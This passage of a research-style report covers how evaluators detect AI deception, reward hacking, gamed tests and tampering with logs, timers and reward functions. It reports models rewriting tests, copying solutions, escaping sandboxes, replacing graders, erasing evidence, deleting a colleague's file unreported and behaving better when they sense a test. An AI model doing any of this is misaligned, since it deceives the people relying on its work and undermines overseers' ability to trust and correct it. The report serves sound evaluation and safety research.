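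The obvious objection to this definition is that deceiving someone normally means trying to mislead them. Filan noted that under the definition, whether a system is deceptive can depend on how badly people form their beliefs. Emmons replied that the definition fits best when a policy is the product of training. He considered a robot that opens a refrigerator door, leading its confused owner to conclude that it has cleaned the house. If the owner's mistake earns the robot a thumbs-up, training will teach it to open the door, but otherwise there is no reason for training to favour the behaviour.

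This is a good answer, but the formal definition doesn't include it. The definition compares only errors and apparent values, so a robot that opened the door by chance could count as deceptive. To show that training favoured a behaviour because it misled people, researchers need a comparison, such as a second model trained on true correctness, and Wen and colleagues included one.

The choice of reference policy causes another difficulty. If the reference is an ideal assistant that teaches its users a great deal, a decent assistant that leaves them less informed could count as deceptive. Emmons and his colleagues considered allowing other reference policies, but decided that this gave people too much freedom to change what the definition meant. Emmons also thought that the theorem would no longer hold.

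Liang and colleagues take a middle position between requiring human-like intent and ignoring what goes on inside the system. They consider a system's effective intent, meaning the outcome it prioritises, and its effective belief, meaning how it represents reality. On this view, the shopping chatbot that claimed a product had a feature it lacked comes closer to deception than the reading model that never saw the relevant part of the story. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* more cautiously treats invented references as reward hacking without claiming strategic deception, which would require a model to act on a difference between what it believes and what it reports.

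Knowing whether an assistant meant to deceive helps predict what it will do next, but doesn't change whether it earned a particular reward. If it won approval by reporting that it had installed a package and the package isn't installed, the evaluator should withdraw the approval either way. An assistant that discards errors out of habit will keep doing so when someone starts to check, and the check will catch it. One that conceals failures on purpose may report honestly whenever it expects a check, so a review it can anticipate will be falsely reassuring. Testers can look for this by running the same tasks with and without a believable notice that someone will inspect the outcome. If false reports are rarer with the notice, the developer has to keep later checks unannounced.

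Researchers have also tried to detect deception with probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. One probe had been almost perfect at recognising flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. When Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe on their own trained model, it did little better than guessing. Their model may still have had some internal sign of its errors, since a probe that works on one kind of deception may fail to transfer to another. But if a probe detects no deception, a developer can't take that as evidence that a system's reports are honest.

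## Testing for gamed checks

The result of an automatic test doesn't depend on how well a system argues for its work, so such a test is a natural remedy for false reports of success. But once the result sets the reward, a system can learn to game the check, which means passing the test without doing the work it was meant to verify.

### Why a passed test persuades

A pass is good evidence because correct programs nearly always pass and incorrect ones usually fail. Suppose a share $c$ of a system's programs is correct and all of those pass, while the false positive rate is $f$. The chance that a passing program is correct is

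$$P(\text{correct}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{c}{c+(1-c)f}$$

If half of the programs are correct and 5% of the incorrect ones pass the tests, a program that passes has a 95% chance of working. Now suppose training teaches the system to get incorrect programs past the tests, so that $f$, the share of incorrect programs that pass, rises to 60%, while the number of correct programs stays the same. The pass rate climbs from 52.5% to 80%, but the chance that a passing program works falls to 62.5%.

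People tend to estimate $f$ from experience with human programmers, whose mistakes usually fail tests because nobody designed them to pass. That experience is a poor guide to a system that learned from test results.

### Answers fitted to known tests

Suppose someone asks a system to write a function that recognises leap years. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that century years must be divisible by 400. The system can see three tests: 2023 is not a leap year, while 2024 and 2000 are. Here are three programs it might write.

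```python
def leap_a(year):
    return year in (2000, 2024)

def leap_b(year):
    return year % 4 == 0

def leap_c(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

All three programs pass every visible test. Program A only lists the right answers, B is an honest attempt that doesn't handle centuries correctly, and C is correct. Held-out tests, which the system never sees, distinguish them.

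| Held-out test | Correct answer | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Yes | No (fails) | Yes | Yes |
| 2400 | Yes | No (fails) | Yes | Yes |
| 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| 1900 | No | No | Yes (fails) | No |

A still passes half of the held-out tests, because it answers "no" to any year it doesn't recognise. If those tests had covered only 2025 and 1900, A would have passed both and B would have failed one. Held-out tests therefore need cases that a shortcut can't get right by default. They also don't show why a program failed, so an evaluator has to read the code to find out that A's author gamed the check while B's author made a mistake.

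### Disabled tests and looked-up solutions

An agent that can edit files can game a test more directly by changing it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 was told not to modify any tests. The model rewrote a test that required two objects to be different so that it required them to be the same, and added a comment justifying the change. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gives agents other shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or inferring an answer from a file's metadata. Altering a timer or a log corrupts the record as well as the test.

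Comparing the test files before and after a run catches edits like Sonnet's, but how much cheating this exposes depends on the model. On one set of tasks, Zhong and colleagues found that Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did more than 79% of their cheating by modifying tests. GPT-5 and o3 used four methods, each at least 14% of the time. Besides editing tests, they wrote code that detected a particular test, counted calls so that the same input could give different answers, or redefined what "equal" means. GPT-5 once built an error code that counted as equal to any text, so two contradictory tests both passed.

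Held-out tests can't catch an agent that looked up the solution, because the solution is correct. Passing them therefore doesn't show that the agent could have solved the task itself. In SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, agents have to fix real bugs in open-source software. The US standards agency NIST points out that newer versions of that software already contain the fixes, so an agent can copy them. NIST also reviewed attempts at Cybench, a set of security challenges, and found that GPT-5 had used answers from the internet to solve tasks three times, and o3 once.

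Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 offensive security tasks and checked every transcript. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. This means 37.1% of the passes were false, and cheating inflated some models' scores as much as fivefold. Models searched for published solutions, read the answer from the evaluation's files and probed the software container they ran in. Earlier audits had reported much lower figures, including 0.3% from NIST, but NIST's figure was a share of all Cybench logs, including failures.

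Agents can also leave the test environment to search for answers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in July, OpenAI agents taking part in a security benchmark called ExploitGym escaped their offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

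### Tasks with no honest solution

In ImpossibleBench, an agent can pass only by cheating, so evaluators don't have to work out which passes are genuine, as they do on an ordinary benchmark. Zhong and colleagues took existing programming tasks and had a language model alter the tests to contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong value, for example that 2024 is not a leap year. The "conflicting" version includes both the original test and the altered one, so the tests also contradict each other. The agent is told that the specification takes priority, so an agent that follows its instructions fails.

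The researchers built 349 tasks of each kind from SWE-bench Verified and 103 of each kind from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained programming puzzles. They discarded SWE-bench tasks if either the official fix or an empty change passed the altered tests. They couldn't check the puzzles in the same way because they had no official solutions for them.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Models also cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy. Hard tasks can involve several files, and the researchers suggest that an agent may need to understand much of the code even to cheat.

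These figures don't estimate how often the models cheat in normal work, where most tasks have an honest solution. A model that solves 80% of its tasks properly and cheats on half of the rest would pass 90%, and one in nine of those passes would come from cheating. The set-up also put some pressure on the models. They were instructed to stop if they found a flawed test, but the software kept returning failed submissions for another try. When Zhong and colleagues let models end a run by flagging the task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Opus 4.1's changed much less.

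Hiding the tests from agents brought successful cheating close to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks, because honest programmers use failing tests to work out what to repair. Read-only access restored performance on the original tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests, but it didn't stop the other methods of cheating.

Another approach is to plant a shortcut in a task that does have an honest solution. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this for a benchmark of command-line tasks. A program can detect when an agent takes one of the planted shortcuts, so evaluators don't have to rely on human inspection or AI judges. However, this method counts only the planted shortcuts, and an agent that recognises them as a test may avoid them while exploiting a flaw the designer overlooked.

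### Reading the transcript and asking the model

Real tasks have no planted bait, and passing one doesn't prove that a model cheated, so evaluators usually look for cheating by reading transcripts or having a language model read them. Every pass on ImpossibleBench is a cheat, so Zhong and colleagues could use it to measure how many cheats a language-model monitor catches. Theirs caught 86% to 89% on the puzzles, but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks.

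In one case the monitor missed, the task was to make a database program stop relying on two outdated settings. The altered test required the program to prefer an outdated setting whenever both old and new were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did so and explained that this preserved "backward compatibility", a common concern in software. The monitor accepted the explanation, although the code did the opposite of what the task required. Zhong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had invented the excuse or misunderstood the task.

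*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gives a more favourable view of AI judges. It compared them with held-out tests and checks for edited test files, and found the judge highly effective in unambiguous cases, with held-out tests adding very little. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because *EvilGenie* also uses LiveCodeBench problems, on which Zhong and colleagues' monitors did well. Judges struggle when the work covers many files and the cheat comes with a plausible reason, and the detectors in RH-Detect also lost accuracy under those conditions.

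Asking the model takes even less effort. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, tried this in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study it published in July. Its security evaluations ask a model to find a hidden string of characters, called a flag, by breaking into a simulated system. The model is supposed to hack, but each task has rules about which systems are in scope. AISI counted an action as cheating if it broke those rules or went outside the scope to reach the goal by a shortcut.

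AISI tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and all of them attempted to cheat, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that weren't the target (including the one they were running on) and probed the evaluation software for leaks. AISI counted the attempts with an AI monitor, which it had refined to reduce false alarms and tested on known examples of cheating. It treats the rates as lower bounds because the monitor may still miss cases. The rates are for attempts, many of which may have failed.

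When AISI asked the models about their behaviour, the models did not consistently admit to the attempts, and they called the attempts wrong less than half the time. Often a model acknowledged the action but described it as allowed. AISI thinks some of these answers may reflect a genuine misunderstanding of the rules. Those answers would be honest, but no more useful for finding out whether the model had cheated.

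The models' written reasoning wasn't much better evidence. It often didn't mention the cheating, and Claude Opus 4.7, which chooses how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any for the action in question. In other cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. AISI had full access to this reasoning for only three of the five models.

In one run, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible by misconfiguring it. The model kept trying to solve it and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have worked against less secure infrastructure.

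AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it cheated. It tested five models, so only a strong trend would have been visible, and the result is weak evidence against the pattern in ImpossibleBench. AISI's explanation is that training details matter as well as raw capability. Even if more capable models cheat no more often, their cheating could be harder to detect and do more damage.

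### How cheating changed one estimate from 11 hours to 270

METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, the model exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal what it had done. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that its cheating rate was the highest METR had recorded for any public model. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating.

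A model can produce such a large gap by cheating on a minority of tasks. METR fits a curve in which the log-odds of success fall by a constant amount each time the task length doubles. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks and honestly solves 40% of 16-hour tasks. The curve through those two points crosses 50% at about 8.5 hours. If the model also cheats on another 25% of the 16-hour tasks, and the evaluator counts these as successes, its measured success rate at that length rises to 65%. The curve then falls so slowly that it crosses 50% at about 150 hours, far beyond the longest task in the example.

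METR also has little data in the same range. Only five of its 228 tasks are meant to take a person 16 hours or more, so a few disputed runs can change the result a lot. There is also no correct way to count those runs. Counting a cheated task as a success credits the model with work it didn't do, while counting it as a failure assumes the model couldn't have done the work honestly. METR considered neither estimate reliable, though it did not believe the model was far ahead of its competitors.

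METR was somewhat reassured that the cheating was so obvious. OpenAI's internal monitoring had caught it and the company had shared what it found, which suggested that the monitoring would also catch more serious problems. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to evade detection.

### The newest models

Several newer models cheat much less. The results that Cawley covered in December come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan. Its reward-hacking benchmark gives 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and measures the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. The table combines figures from Gray Swan's page with others that Faisal reports.

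| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

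OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates. The order among those seven is uncertain, because the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between them and the models at the bottom of the table is much too large to be noise. An average over 25 scenarios can also hide cheating concentrated in one of them, since a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score only 4%. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

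Tests of Claude Fable 5.2 that peralice posted on a forum in November are a reason for caution. In one environment designed to tempt models, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

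If those two rates held generally and Fable 5.2 recognised 80% of a developer's tests as tests, the developer would measure a cheating rate of about 12%, roughly a third of the rate in work that the model took to be real. Nobody knows whether they do. peralice's work was quick and tentative, and the comparison comes from one environment and one added sentence, which peralice chose because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier tests. After a reader's comment, peralice changed the post's title, which had called the model paranoid.

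On peralice's unfinished benchmark, Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30% of runs. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% on average, and nearly all of its cheating was in two environments. Both models scored 4.1% on Gray Swan's benchmark. A cheating rate evidently depends as much on which temptations the benchmark includes as on the model, so comparing rates from different benchmarks is risky.

Fable 5.2 gave its misleading accounts of its own code on peralice's benchmark. peralice then tried a task from an ordinary benchmark that had unintended exploitable flaws, and raised the target score to make honest success difficult. Fable 5.2 moved an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the test measured, and tuned its solution to the test cases. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders and overstates its results about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If so, its low score on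 peralice's benchmark may partly reflect skill at recognising tasks designed to catch cheating.

Anthropic's own investigations suggest that this generation of models often recognises tests. For Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released alongside Fable, awareness of being tested appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. These figures come from cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, who complains that Anthropic says little about whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. One way to find out is to run the same tasks with and without the added line, as peralice did.

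Low rates for single agents may not carry over to teams either. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before they could see anyone else's work, 33% cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. Developers who plan to run agents in teams with shared records should test them that way.

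Evidence from everyday use is harder to interpret. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier labelled 217 of them as reward hacking and 45 as test tampering. Nobody has verified the incidents, and calculating a rate would require knowing how many tasks went well. The complaints still show that users run into gamed checks outside the laboratory.

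### When the task was badly specified

A shortcut sometimes reveals more about the task than about the model. The research group Palisade told models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess program they couldn't beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's o3 hacked the environment in 88% of its runs. It edited the file that stored the board instead of outplaying Stockfish.

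Whether that is cheating depends on what the request meant. A programmer testing how Stockfish behaves in a hopeless position would edit the same file, as would a player practising how to finish off a won game. A model with access to the computer's files might reasonably treat the exercise as a puzzle whose point is to find the loophole. But most people who ask for a win at chess mean a win by legal moves, and a model that can locate and rewrite the board file has enough information about chess to infer this. The experiment shows that o3 will use an unintended loophole, but it is weaker evidence that o3 will break a rule it has understood.

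Stating the rule more clearly helps to separate the two. Zhong and colleagues compared four versions of the instructions on LiveCodeBench puzzles in which a test contradicted the specification. The loosest version told models to follow the specification and pass all the tests. Doing both was impossible, so a model that fitted its code to the faulty test was still following one of the two instructions. GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under this version, but only 1% of the time under the strictest, which told models to stop and explain if a test contradicted the specification. Most of its cheating on these puzzles therefore looks like a response to unclear instructions. Unclear instructions don't explain o3's 33% cheating rate under the strictest version, or GPT-5's 54% on the SWE-bench tasks, where the instructions were also strict.

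Clear rules had a similar effect on Kouremetis's security tasks. Explicit prohibitions and a threat of automatic failure reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight of the 22 models still produced false passes and four cheated more than before. Cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the evaluation's infrastructure.

Another test is to vary what the model believes about its grader. A model that has honestly misread a task will misread it whether or not it thinks anyone is watching. The forum post *Why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's gaming depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's capability and whether partial success would earn points. That suggests reward-seeking, at least for this model.

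Test designers still bear part of the responsibility. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies eight kinds of flaw that recur in agent benchmarks, turns them into a checklist, and argues that designers should make benchmarks secure from the start. A check can also fail an agent that did everything the task description asked. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* cites an audit in which OpenAI found that 18.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it examined had tests for functions that the description never mentioned. Training on such tasks would reward guessing what the grader checks over doing what the user asked.

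The regret test can judge a single result no matter who was at fault, but what to do next depends on who was. In one example from Gray Swan's benchmark, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The request didn't say that file was off limits, but a competent colleague would have asked first, so rewriting the request would fix only part of the problem. But if the request in the leap-year example had said only "divisible by 4", program B would have done exactly what it was told, and the designer should correct the request and run the task again.

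Evaluators also have to look at failures. If an agent finds a contradictory test, leaves it unchanged and reports the contradiction, it has done what its user wanted, but a grader that counts only passes gives it zero.

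## Testing for corrupted records and reward channels

Closer review exposes flattery, false reports and most gamed checks because the evidence of what happened is intact. Once a system has altered that evidence, reviewing the same records for longer doesn't help. Suppose evaluators approve 100 deployments, 20 of which failed, and the system has falsified the logs of those failures to look exactly like successes. However long reviewers studied the logs, they would withdraw no approvals, so the regret rate would be zero. If they compared the logs with an accurate record from another source, they would withdraw 20 approvals, and the regret rate would be 20%.

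*Evaluation Blindness* (2026) defines a failure as invisible if every measurement in use stays within its normal range. The failure remains invisible for as long as the set of measurements stays the same. In practice, such failures surface when someone adds a new monitor, when the harm shows up somewhere nobody was measuring, or when a person examines the output directly.

### Records, instruments and the reward computation

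In the online shop from the start of this report, a timer measures how quickly pages load, a log stores the readings, and a script turns the log into a score. A system could tamper with the measurement by editing the log, which is a record, or by making the timer, which is an instrument, stop early. It could also rewrite the script so that every log earns full marks. This is reward tampering, because it changes how the reward is computed.

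Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, separated these cases with causal diagrams, in which arrows show what can affect what. Let $A$ be the system's action, $S$ the state of the world, $O$ what the reward function observes, and $R$ the reward. The intended route to a reward is

$$A\to S\to O\to R$$

Two other routes avoid the task. Let $\Theta^{O}$ stand for how observations depend on the world, and $\Theta^{R}$ for the settings of the reward function. Tampering with the reward function's inputs follows the route

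$$A\to\Theta^{O}\to O\to R$$

and tampering with the function itself follows

$$A\to\Theta^{R}\to R$$

They illustrated both with a grid game in which an agent is supposed to push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. In one version, the reward function mistakenly gives points for rocks instead of diamonds, but the agent can step on squares that change what each object is worth. The highest-scoring agent makes diamonds valuable as well, then delivers both. In another version, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds over its own camera, so that the goal area appears to be full of them.

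The first version also includes a user who corrects the reward function whenever the agent passes by, so an agent whose faulty reward function gives it high rewards has a reason to stay away. Avoiding a correction leaves no altered file, so evaluators need to confirm that their corrections took effect as well as check for unauthorised changes.

A route in the diagram means only that tampering could benefit the system, but the absence of a route rules out that incentive. The paper uses this to look for training designs in which the system would gain nothing by tampering.

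### Why one reward signal is not enough

Two years earlier, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, asked what a system can learn if the reward it observes may be false. They write $\dot r$ for the true reward in a situation $s$ and $\hat r$ for the observed one. A corruption function $C_s$ connects the two:

$$\hat r=C_s(\dot r)$$

$C_s$ leaves the reward unchanged where nothing is wrong. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes the maximum reward of 1 whatever the true reward is.

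Suppose the robot observes a reward of 1 in the shower and 0.8 for baking cakes. Here are two possible explanations.

| | Observed reward | True reward if the shower reading is false | True reward if the baking reading is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in the shower | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Baking cakes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The observations are the same in both cases, so the robot can't tell which is true. If it always bakes, it loses nothing when the shower reading is false, but loses 0.8 points per step when the baking reading is false. If it always showers, the losses are reversed. If it divides its time equally, it loses 0.4 points per step in either case, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller loss.

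Everitt and colleagues proved a general version, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem. If any true reward and any form of corruption are possible, every strategy's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst strategy. As in the table, the proof pairs each possible world with one where every true reward $r$ becomes $1-r$ and the corruption changes so that the observations stay the same. A strategy's true rewards in the two worlds add up to a fixed total, so if it does well in one, it does badly in the other.

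The theorem allows every kind of corruption, which makes the observed reward worthless as evidence. But limiting the corruption doesn't necessarily prevent large losses. The researchers constructed environments with $n$ risky situations, at most two of them corrupt, in which a learner could still lose $1-1/n$ of a point per step, or 99% of the maximum reward when there are 100 situations. Even a learner that treated the observed reward only as evidence about the true one could lose this much. An ordinary reinforcement learner observes a situation's reward only while in that situation, so if a corrupt situation shows a falsely high reward, nothing the learner observes elsewhere will contradict it.

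The solution is to let the learner find out about one situation while it is in another. For example, a supervisor might carefully evaluate the shower while the robot is in the kitchen. Suppose the robot can read the reward for both rooms from either room, and it knows that readings taken in at most one of the rooms are corrupt. The shower makes every reading taken there come out as 1.

| Where the robot takes the reading | Reward shown for the shower | Reward shown for the kitchen |
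|---|---|---|
| Shower | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 1 |

The readings disagree, so one of the rooms must be corrupting them. If the shower is corrupting them, the true reward is 0 in the shower and 1 in the kitchen. If the kitchen is, the true reward is 1 in both. The robot can't tell which is the case, but it can safely stay in the kitchen, where the true reward is 1 either way. A robot that could read only the room it was in would see a 1 in each and have no reason to choose the kitchen.

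If a third room also showed 0 for the shower and 1 for the kitchen, the robot could infer that the shower was corrupt, because otherwise two rooms would have to be corrupt. In general, if at most $q$ sources are corrupt, a majority vote among more than $2q$ sources gives the right answer. A single source known to be safe is also enough.

This rule only works if the sources can't all fail together. Three log files count as one source if the same account can rewrite them all. If three sources each have an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, at least two of them will be corrupt 2.8% of the time. If one account controls all three, the figure is 10%. Both figures assume that corruption is accidental. Evaluators should ask which sources a system could reach if it can choose what to alter.

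### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault to explain why it is difficult for evaluators to learn what happened by asking the system. If this were easy, they might not need cameras and logs.

The system includes a predictor trained to forecast what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People judge the forecast videos, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the system carries out the plan with the best-looking video. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a picture of it in front of the camera, the video may look just as good as one in which the thief never gets in.

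To forecast the faked video correctly, the predictor has to represent, in some form, that the camera will no longer show the room. But its training rewards it only for predicting the video, not for reporting what is in the room. The proposed remedy is to add a reporter, a component that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train the reporter on simple cases where they were sure of the answer, and hope that it also gave truthful answers in harder ones.

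Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A direct translator turns what the predictor has worked out into an answer. A human simulator answers with what a person watching the video would believe. They agree on every simple case because people get those right. When a plan fools people into believing the diamond is safe, the simulator also answers that it is safe, while the translator answers that it is gone.

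Mistakes in the training answers make the problem worse by favouring a human simulator over a translator. If misleading videos cause people to answer 20 of 1,000 training cases wrongly, a perfect simulator matches all 1,000 answers, while a perfect translator matches only 980.

Christiano and colleagues thought it sensible to install many independent sensors but did not want to rely on them. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool every sensor, and they considered it dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it. They wanted a training method that would work even in the worst case, so their counterexample shows how a reporter could fail but not how often real training would produce a reporter that fails.

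### Detecting tampering without knowing the truth

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned this problem into experiments on language models. Each example describes some events and gives the results of several measurements. In a trusted set of simple examples, the measurements are always right. In an untrusted set, all the measurements sometimes indicate success even though the attempt failed. A detector has to pick out these fake successes without being given the true answers for the untrusted set.

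One of the four datasets consists of short programs in which a robber and a protector act on a virtual vault, followed by three checks for the diamond. All three checks passed in half of the untrusted training examples, and the diamond was missing in a fifth of the examples that passed.

The researchers scored each detector by how often it ranked a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing would score 50%. When the measurements contradict each other, something has probably interfered with at least one of them. The researchers trained one detector to recognise this clumsy tampering, then applied it to cases in which all the measurements agreed.

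Their methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets, but none matched the best achievable performance. On a dataset of stories about AI systems with profit targets, some detectors did worse than guessing, because a feature that marked success in the trusted stories was more common among the fakes. The simple baselines did better than their methods on a dataset about whether programs were correct.

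These early experiments used artificial data, and no AI system in them had learned to tamper with anything. The dataset about programs is also closer to gaming checks than to tampering, since its fake successes are faulty programs that do pass their tests.

Later work has made only partial progress. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested detectors that look for unusual activity inside a model. They trained two models to answer correctly when a prompt contained certain names and to use a faulty rule when it contained others. The detectors were given labelled examples of normal behaviour only, and then had to spot when a model was using the faulty rule. On the same scale as before, the best average score was about 94% for Mistral 7B but only 79% for Llama 3.1 8B.

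No detector worked for every model and task. Earlier versions of these datasets used only one name for each kind of behaviour, and adding more names usually made detection harder, so the earlier detectors had probably been recognising the name instead of the faulty reasoning. Johnston and colleagues thought such methods might be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes uses would need better detectors and better ways to test them.

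### What evaluators have caught

Evaluators have found tampering in real tests without needing to read a model's internal activity. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) described several cases, most of them involving OpenAI's o3. In one, METR asked for a fast program for a graphics chip. The program copied the answer that the scorer had already calculated and corrupted a measuring instrument by interfering with the timing, so it appeared to run almost instantly. In another, o3 corrupted the reward computation by replacing the grading function with one that always reported success.

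In the 2025 chess study by Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade, o3 edited the file that recorded the board position. A separate list of the moves played would expose this kind of edit, because the moves would not lead to the position in the file.

METR found such runs in two ways. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, it looked for implausibly high scores and then read those runs. Where it found tampering, it read every other run on that group of tasks and discovered many more attempts, most of which had gone unnoticed because they hadn't raised the score. In another set, HCAST, many tasks could only be passed or failed, so a high score was not suspicious. METR instead used a language model to flag suspicious HCAST runs for people to review.

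An earlier version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of its HCAST runs. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, possibly because the model could see the whole scoring function. On one RE-Bench task, the model cheated at some point in every run. These figures cover all reward hacking, so tampering alone would be less common.

METR also tried both detection methods on the same runs of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The language model found four genuine cases and the search for high scores found three, but only two cases were on both lists. Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate the size of an animal population. If the two methods miss cases independently, the estimated total is

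$$\frac{4\times 3}{2}=6$$

The two methods together found five exploits, which suggests that they missed one. This estimate is very rough because there are so few cases, and it is probably too low because both methods are likely to miss subtle exploits. For example, a broken timer that shows a 10% improvement is easier to overlook than one that shows a program running a thousand times faster.

Much of o3's cheating probably did not come from misunderstanding the user. After o3 planned to cheat on one task, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intentions, and it answered "no" every time. On another task, it planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts even though the instructions said the work would help scientists and have real-world consequences. People attempting METR's tasks were paid for high scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in the way the models did.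 A few had started their clocks late, which also corrupts a time measurement.

Newer models produce cases that are harder to classify. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes one that Anthropic found during automated evaluations of the model's research abilities. The model had to make a training program run faster, and it moved the computation into a part of the program that the timer did not cover. The timer worked correctly and its readings were genuine, so checking them would not have exposed the problem. Timing the whole program would have shown that it was no faster.

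In another test from the same system card, Mythos Preview found the data that the grader would use and trained its forecasting model on them. This is a gamed check because the forecasts did match the data, but the score didn't measure how well the forecasting model would predict new data.

A system can also reach a correct result but leave a false record of how it got there. This year METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes one case in which an internal OpenAI model was told to use a particular piece of software. The model ignored the instructions and added code to erase the evidence of how it had reached its answer. Checking the answer might not have exposed this, so an evaluator who cares about the method needs an independent record of the work, such as a list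 of the programs that ran.

Tampering can also outlast the run in which it occurs. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, studied agents that repeatedly rewrite their own harness, the software that runs them, scores them and stores the results. Their illustration is a large, mostly harmless update in which two lines replace the recorded accuracy with a perfect score. A language model read each round of changes in public records from five systems and flagged 18% to 85% of rounds, depending on the system.

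In the two systems that ran longest, the final best agents still contained an average of 3.5 and 5.2 flagged changes. Some of these dated from the first ten rounds and had survived for dozens more. If a system uses a false score to decide which version to keep, every later version may inherit the fault, so checking each change is safer than waiting for the final result.

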